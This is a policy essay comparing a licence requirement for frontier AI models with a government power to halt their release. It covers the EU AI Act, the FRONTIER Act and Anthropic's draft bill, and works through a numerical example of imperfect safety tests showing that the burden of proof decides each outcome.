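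The October article in Common Dreams argued that Congress should not let a frontier developer sell shares to the public without a federal licence. The licence would require independent evaluation before deployment, a power to pause training or release, and insurance. The article's main reason, like the white paper's, was that no later payment can make up for a catastrophe. Linking the licence to a sale of shares would give the government leverage when a company needs its approval. But it would address the danger poorly, because a developer that stayed private could build the same model without a licence.

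Other lawmakers want to ban some systems or delay them. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed to ban the release of "superintelligence" and to pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. Representative Ro Khanna planned a bill against models that can improve themselves, which would apply until federal safeguards were in place (Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026)). A pause that lasts until an agency exists leaves open what the agency would do, but if the agency decided which models could go ahead, the pause would end in a licensing system.

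### Permission to release or a power to halt

A licence requirement keeps a model off the market until an official approves it, while a power to halt allows its release unless an official blocks it. The two systems differ most when nobody knows whether a model is dangerous, and they can reach the same result when tests clearly show that it is dangerous or harmless.

| Arrangement | If officials do nothing | Who has to make the case |
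|---|---|---|
| Deployment licence, as proposed in 2023 | The model waits | The developer shows the regulator that it meets the safety standards |
| EU AI Act | The model goes on sale | The Commission has to find a restriction necessary and appropriate |
| FRONTIER Act | The model goes on sale | The secretary of commerce can act first, then has to support the order with evidence |
| Anthropic's draft | The model goes on sale | The Department of Commerce has to persuade a judge first |

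In the earlier illustration of imperfect tests, 920 of 1,000 new models passed, and 20 of those 920 were dangerous. The test results don't distinguish among the 920, so each has about a 2.2% chance of being dangerous.

If a licensing law required the developer to show that this chance was below 1%, no developer could do so with these tests, and the regulator would have to refuse all 920 models, 900 of them harmless. If officials instead had to show that a model was more likely than not to be dangerous before they could halt it, they could not halt any of the 920, including the 20 dangerous ones. The evidence is the same in both systems, so the burden of proof determines the outcome for every model.

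Licensing is not always the stricter system, however. If the law accepted a 5% chance, all 920 models would get licences, and the 20 dangerous ones would reach the market with official approval. The two systems would then differ mainly in how they handled the 80 models that failed. A licensing authority could withhold permission, while officials with a power to halt would have to notice the result, prepare a case and win it. Anyone arguing for or against licensing therefore also needs to specify the standard that applicants must meet.

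The House bill and Anthropic's draft let officials use the power to halt only against a foreseeable, imminent danger. Officials cannot identify a particular danger from an ability that nobody has discovered, so in practice they could use the power only after somebody had found the ability. They might argue that a serious accident is foreseeable whenever a company releases a system it does not understand, as Bengio and colleagues argued about liability in 2024. But a court would probably hesitate to call the danger imminent in every such case, because the argument would apply to nearly every frontier model.

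How soon officials learn of an unexpected capability is critical. The FRONTIER Act would give them reports from verifiers and companies, but a developer could publish its report on a new model on the day of release. If the model were behind an API, officials could still read the report and restrict the model a week later. That would be too late for an open-weight model, because an emergency order would bind the developer and anyone who knowingly helped it break the order, but could not remove copies that strangers had already downloaded.

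A law could place the burden of proof differently for different decisions. A developer might offer a model through an API unless officials objected, but need permission before publishing the weights. If a verifier found the safeguards inadequate, the developer could be required to show that it had fixed them before expanding access. The House bill already contains most of the provisions needed for this. Its verifiers would judge whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, which is close to what Marcus wanted companies to prove to outside scientists in 2023. But a company could keep selling a model whose benefits did not outweigh those risks if the danger was not yet imminent.
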